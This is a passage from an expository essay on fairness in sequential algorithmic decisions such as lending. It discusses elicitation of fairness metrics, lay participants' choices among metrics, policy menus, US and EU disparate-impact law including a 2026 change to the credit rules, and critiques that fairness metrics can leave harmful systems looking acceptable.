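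With twenty applicants, the regulator must compare the probabilities of getting the loan across 190 pairs, but an outsider normally sees only who got it. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) reduces the work by asking an auditor to report only one violation at a time.

Like the meritocratic rule, the regulator's test compares only people in the same round. Gillen and colleagues chose this partly so that the algorithm could improve without being bound by its early mistakes. They add that if the rule applied across rounds, no algorithm could always keep both losses and violations low. So the method can learn which people a regulator considers similar, but not what the regulator considers fair over the year.

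### Comparing whole systems

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, ask for a different kind of judgement. They show someone the error rates of two systems and ask which is better. For two groups, they assume that the person's answers follow a cost of the form

(1 − λ)·(a · r) + λ·(b · |r_red − r_blue|)

In lending, the two error rates in r are the share of repayers whom the bank refuses and the share of defaulters whom it approves. The weights a measure how bad each error is, the weights b measure how bad a gap in each error rate is, and λ sets the importance of gaps relative to errors. The method finds these numbers in three stages.

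It starts with systems that treat both groups identically, so the gap term is zero and the answers depend only on a. For example, system A refuses 30 per cent of repayers and approves 10 per cent of defaulters, while system B refuses 10 per cent and approves 20 per cent. Someone who finds A and B equally good must give approving defaulters twice the weight of refusing repayers, because 0.2·a₁ = 0.1·a₂.

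To find b, the method gives one group a trivial rule, such as approving everyone, and varies the other group's error rates. This fixes in advance which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values cause no difficulty. A binary search finds λ, using each answer to discard part of the remaining range.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested this on randomly generated metrics with two to five outcomes and two to five groups, and recovered them closely. When they also ranked 100 classifiers for each of four real datasets, the recovered metrics reproduced the true ranking almost perfectly and did better than standard metrics such as accuracy.

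However, a computer gave all the answers, using a formula of exactly the form the paper assumes. By the paper's query counts, with logarithms taken to base 2, two outcomes and two groups require about 550 comparisons, and five outcomes and five groups require about 68,000. Nobody could answer that many questions carefully, though a less precise result would need fewer. The guarantees allow for mistakes when two systems are nearly equal in quality, but not for a person who changes their mind halfway through.

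The assumed form also limits what the method can find. In the original formula, a gap of 20 points is twice as bad as a gap of 10. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to squared gaps, which would make the 20-point gap four times as bad.

Neither version deals with time, but similar comparisons could. Suppose an official says that two refusals a year ago matter as much as one refusal today. If a decision's weight is multiplied by a constant γ_p each month, then γ_p¹² = 0.5, so γ_p is about 0.94. If the official's other answers imply a very different value, the constant-rate formula is wrong for that official, which is useful to know before training an agent on it.

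### Whose judgements?

These methods reduce vagueness by turning one person's intuitions into numbers, but they do not help much when people disagree. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that the answers could come from an expert, a panel or a whole population of users. In the last case, users' engagement with two versions of an internet service would show which they prefer. A bank that relied on engagement would leave out everyone who had stopped applying for loans.

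Pooling people's answers can also override a minority's preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of training language models, in which developers fit a single reward model to the preferences of many people. The majority's preferences dominated. Learning the different kinds of preference separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The data contained no noise, so careless answers cannot explain the problem. But a bank with separate models would still have to choose between conflicting preferences, because it has to approve or reject each application.

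Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI expertise to make choices usually left to specialists. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a credit-rating system trained on 1,000 German records. They chose which features to protect, such as gender or age, and then picked a metric and a tolerance for each.

The 26 people in the analysis each protected about six features on average. They protected gender and foreign-worker status most often, with 21 people choosing each, but 15 also protected whether an applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features. Their most frequent choice was *counterfactual fairness*, which measures whether the decision would stay the same if only the protected feature changed. Nobody chose demographic parity, although specialists use it widely.

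The participants also set strict limits. Their average tolerance was 6 per cent for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2 per cent for equalized odds by foreign-worker status. Luo and colleagues contrast such figures with a US legal benchmark that allows a 20 per cent deviation. That benchmark is a ratio, so the figures are not directly comparable. Approval rates of 40 and 50 per cent just meet it, with a gap of 10 percentage points. The participants' limits were still stricter than that gap, but they did not have to say in any task how much accuracy or profit they would give up. Because static criteria conflict with one another, a bank might be unable to satisfy even one participant's full list.

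Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but left four out of the analysis because they judged fairness by which information the system used and whether it judged everyone by the same relevant facts, not by how the results differed between groups. Excluding them made sense for a study of outcome metrics, but a bank that used the same procedure to choose its policy would leave out one side of the disagreement. The sample was also small, young and mostly university-educated, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

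### Choosing from a menu

People who cannot agree on a weight for fairness may still agree on a policy. Suppose the bank has four candidates:

| Policy | Profit | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 97 | 6 |
| C | 90 | 5 |
| D | 88 | 9 |

C beats D on both measures, so nobody who cares only about profit and the gap has a reason to choose D. If each point of the gap costs λ units of profit, A is best when λ is below about 0.21, B is best between 0.21 and 7, and C is best above 7. Two directors whose values of λ differ by a factor of thirty could therefore both choose B, and settling on λ first would not change their decision.

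*FAReL* argues that people can rarely say in advance how much performance they would trade for fairness, so it gives them a range of policies for sequential decisions to choose from. The agent receives separate scores for performance and for each chosen fairness criterion, and it learns many policies that no other known policy beats on every score. A single neural network represents all these policies. The user states the desired total for each score, and the network picks actions that led to similar totals during training.

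The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, an agent builds a team of 100 employees from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In the other, an agent decides which credit-card transactions to check for fraud, without burdening customers from one continent more than those from another. In the hiring simulation, the agent achieved high group fairness with only a small loss of performance. An agent trained on performance alone did well on all the group criteria for men and women, but less well on individual fairness.

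Two formulas measured whether similar individuals were treated alike. One compares the hiring probabilities of every pair of applicants, and the other compares each applicant's decision with those for the five most similar applicants. Although both formulas express the same everyday principle, policies that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. A menu that showed only one of them would have hidden this conflict. In fraud detection, the trade-offs between performance and some of the group criteria were also larger.

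The menu of policies depends on which fairness criteria the designers choose before training and how many past decisions each criterion covers. Fairness over a long history doesn't guarantee fairness over any shorter part of it. There may also be far too many policies to show, so the menu displays a representative selection, and whoever makes that selection can influence the result without stating a preference.

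The profits and wealth gaps from the Eutopia experiments also form a small set of options to choose from. Seeing these figures would help the directors understand their choice, but the residents might choose differently.

### Leaving the choice to law

A legislature can make a decision about values that binds even the people who disagree with it. US civil rights law has long answered some of the eight questions. Under *disparate impact* doctrine, a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that an employer can defend such a policy by showing business necessity. The law thus names the groups and sets a standard, though not a numerical one, for how much of the main goal may be given up for fairness.

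Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate-impact doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. In consumer credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977.

The federal government has turned against this approach. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aiming to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that such liability violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment because it pushes institutions to adjust results along racial lines. The order tells agencies to give such cases low priority and pushes them to ask courts to lift earlier settlements, according to *Trump's Executive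 Order* by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which opposes the order. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the 1991 amendment still stands. The National Association of Realtors reports that the order also asks the attorney general whether federal authority overrides state laws of this kind.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed the effects test from the credit rules in Regulation B. Its final rule of 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, also states that the credit act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Husch Blackwell says the bureau had never taken this position before. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that the position contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final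 Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement*.

Suppose a bank's neutral cut-off approves 50 per cent of blue applicants and 30 per cent of red ones. The ratio is 0.6, below the usual benchmark of 0.8. The bank might have had to justify the cut-off under the old rule, but under the new one the unequal result alone does not violate the federal credit act, although other federal or state laws may still apply. The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. This makes the rule less useful in a town like Eutopia, where most of the disparity comes from who applies. The rule also adds prohibitions and conditions for credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups, which will make these programmes harder for lenders to run.

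The EU still tests for unequal effects under its Race Equality Directive of 2000. A neutral rule counts as indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive gives no numerical threshold. Lee and colleagues stress that liability in European law depends on context, and on finding a legitimate comparator whom the decision-maker treated better without justification. A programmer therefore has to decide in advance whom to compare, which a court does only after the event.

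US and EU law now differ on unequal effects in credit, and both leave much of the metric undefined. Neither specifies a discount factor or how quickly an old refusal should stop counting. A ratio test can also give a different result from a gap test. Approval rates of 2 and 4 per cent fail the 0.8 benchmark although they are only 2 points apart, while rates of 80 and 100 per cent meet it with a gap of 20 points.

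Public consultation does not necessarily give the public any power. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, said that most were opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. A citizens' panel with authority to choose the metric would transfer power. Luo and colleagues' study indirectly supports giving such a panel time to discuss. Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities during a single session, so a formula fitted to their first answers would have recorded views they soon revised.

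### Rules for acting

All the formulas so far compare results between people. Researchers in ethical planning instead write rules for what an agent must, may or must not do in each situation. Nashed and colleagues compare ethical planning with fairness research and argue that each field has something the other lacks.

Their main example is a power plant that sets prices and sometimes has to cut off a neighbourhood. A fairness researcher would check whether some groups suffer more outages than others. An ethical planning researcher would look for a rule about which cuts are permissible and model their later effects. The rule might forbid cutting off any area without backup generators while an area with them still has power. Such a rule can protect people in every decision, whereas equal outage rates protect them only on average. But most outages might still fall on one ethnic group under this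 rule, and nobody would notice without comparing the groups.

Nashed and colleagues prefer such constraints to the more common approach of changing the reward. A reward puts all outcomes on one scale, so enough of one good will always outweigh a harm. If an outage subtracts 100 points and each unit of cheap power adds 1, the agent will accept an outage to gain 101 units. A constraint can rule out that exchange. Writing one also forces designers to state their moral assumptions in terms they can explain to people outside the field. However, Nashed and colleagues concede that finding the right constraints is about as hard as choosing a definition of fairness.

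Designers make much of the choice earlier, when they decide what the state contains. If the state leaves out backup generators, the agent cannot follow a rule about them. Nashed and colleagues find that designers seldom explain these decisions and rarely involve the full range of affected people. They knew of no rigorous study of who is harmed by sequential decision systems in actual use. So a programmer may answer several of the eight questions without realising that anyone else would have answered differently.

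### A fair share of harm

Even a carefully chosen metric can make a harmful system look acceptable. Overdorf and colleagues argue that fairness methods often take the system's goal for granted and only spread its effects evenly. In their examples, a credit-scoring system distributes sub-prime loans equally, and predictive policing satisfies a fairness constraint although the policing itself harms vulnerable people. In another, a ride-hailing company could give drivers of every group the same chances and similar earnings while its algorithm keeps all their wages low.

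Suppose a lender sells a loan that leaves the average borrower 200 dollars poorer, and sells it to 30 per cent of each group. The gaps between the groups in approvals and in wealth losses are both zero. A welfare function that counted borrowers' wealth would register the harm, since both groups lose. The ride-hailing case is harder, because comparing drivers with one another does not show how the company splits revenue with them. A metric that also compared drivers with the company would show this, but the company has little reason to choose one. Overdorf and colleagues also warn that companies may consider only legally protected groups, and so appear fair while avoiding wider complaints.

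Defenders of explicit metrics can reply that a written formula is easier to criticise. If the company states that it compares only drivers, anyone can object that it has left itself out of the comparison. If a manager decides case by case, or an agent maximises profit with no stated criterion, critics first have to work out what standard the company is using. Nashed and colleagues similarly argue that writing constraints makes moral assumptions explicit.

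The reply depends on outsiders having access and some power. Nashed and colleagues explain that auditing most sequential systems requires access to the agent, its policy and the software that connects them, and the public may not even know where such systems are in use. A company can also publish its formula and ignore every objection. Overdorf and colleagues therefore call for regulation, taxation and democratic governance that would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Someone with that authority could also decide that the system should not run, and none of the 256 metrics includes that option.
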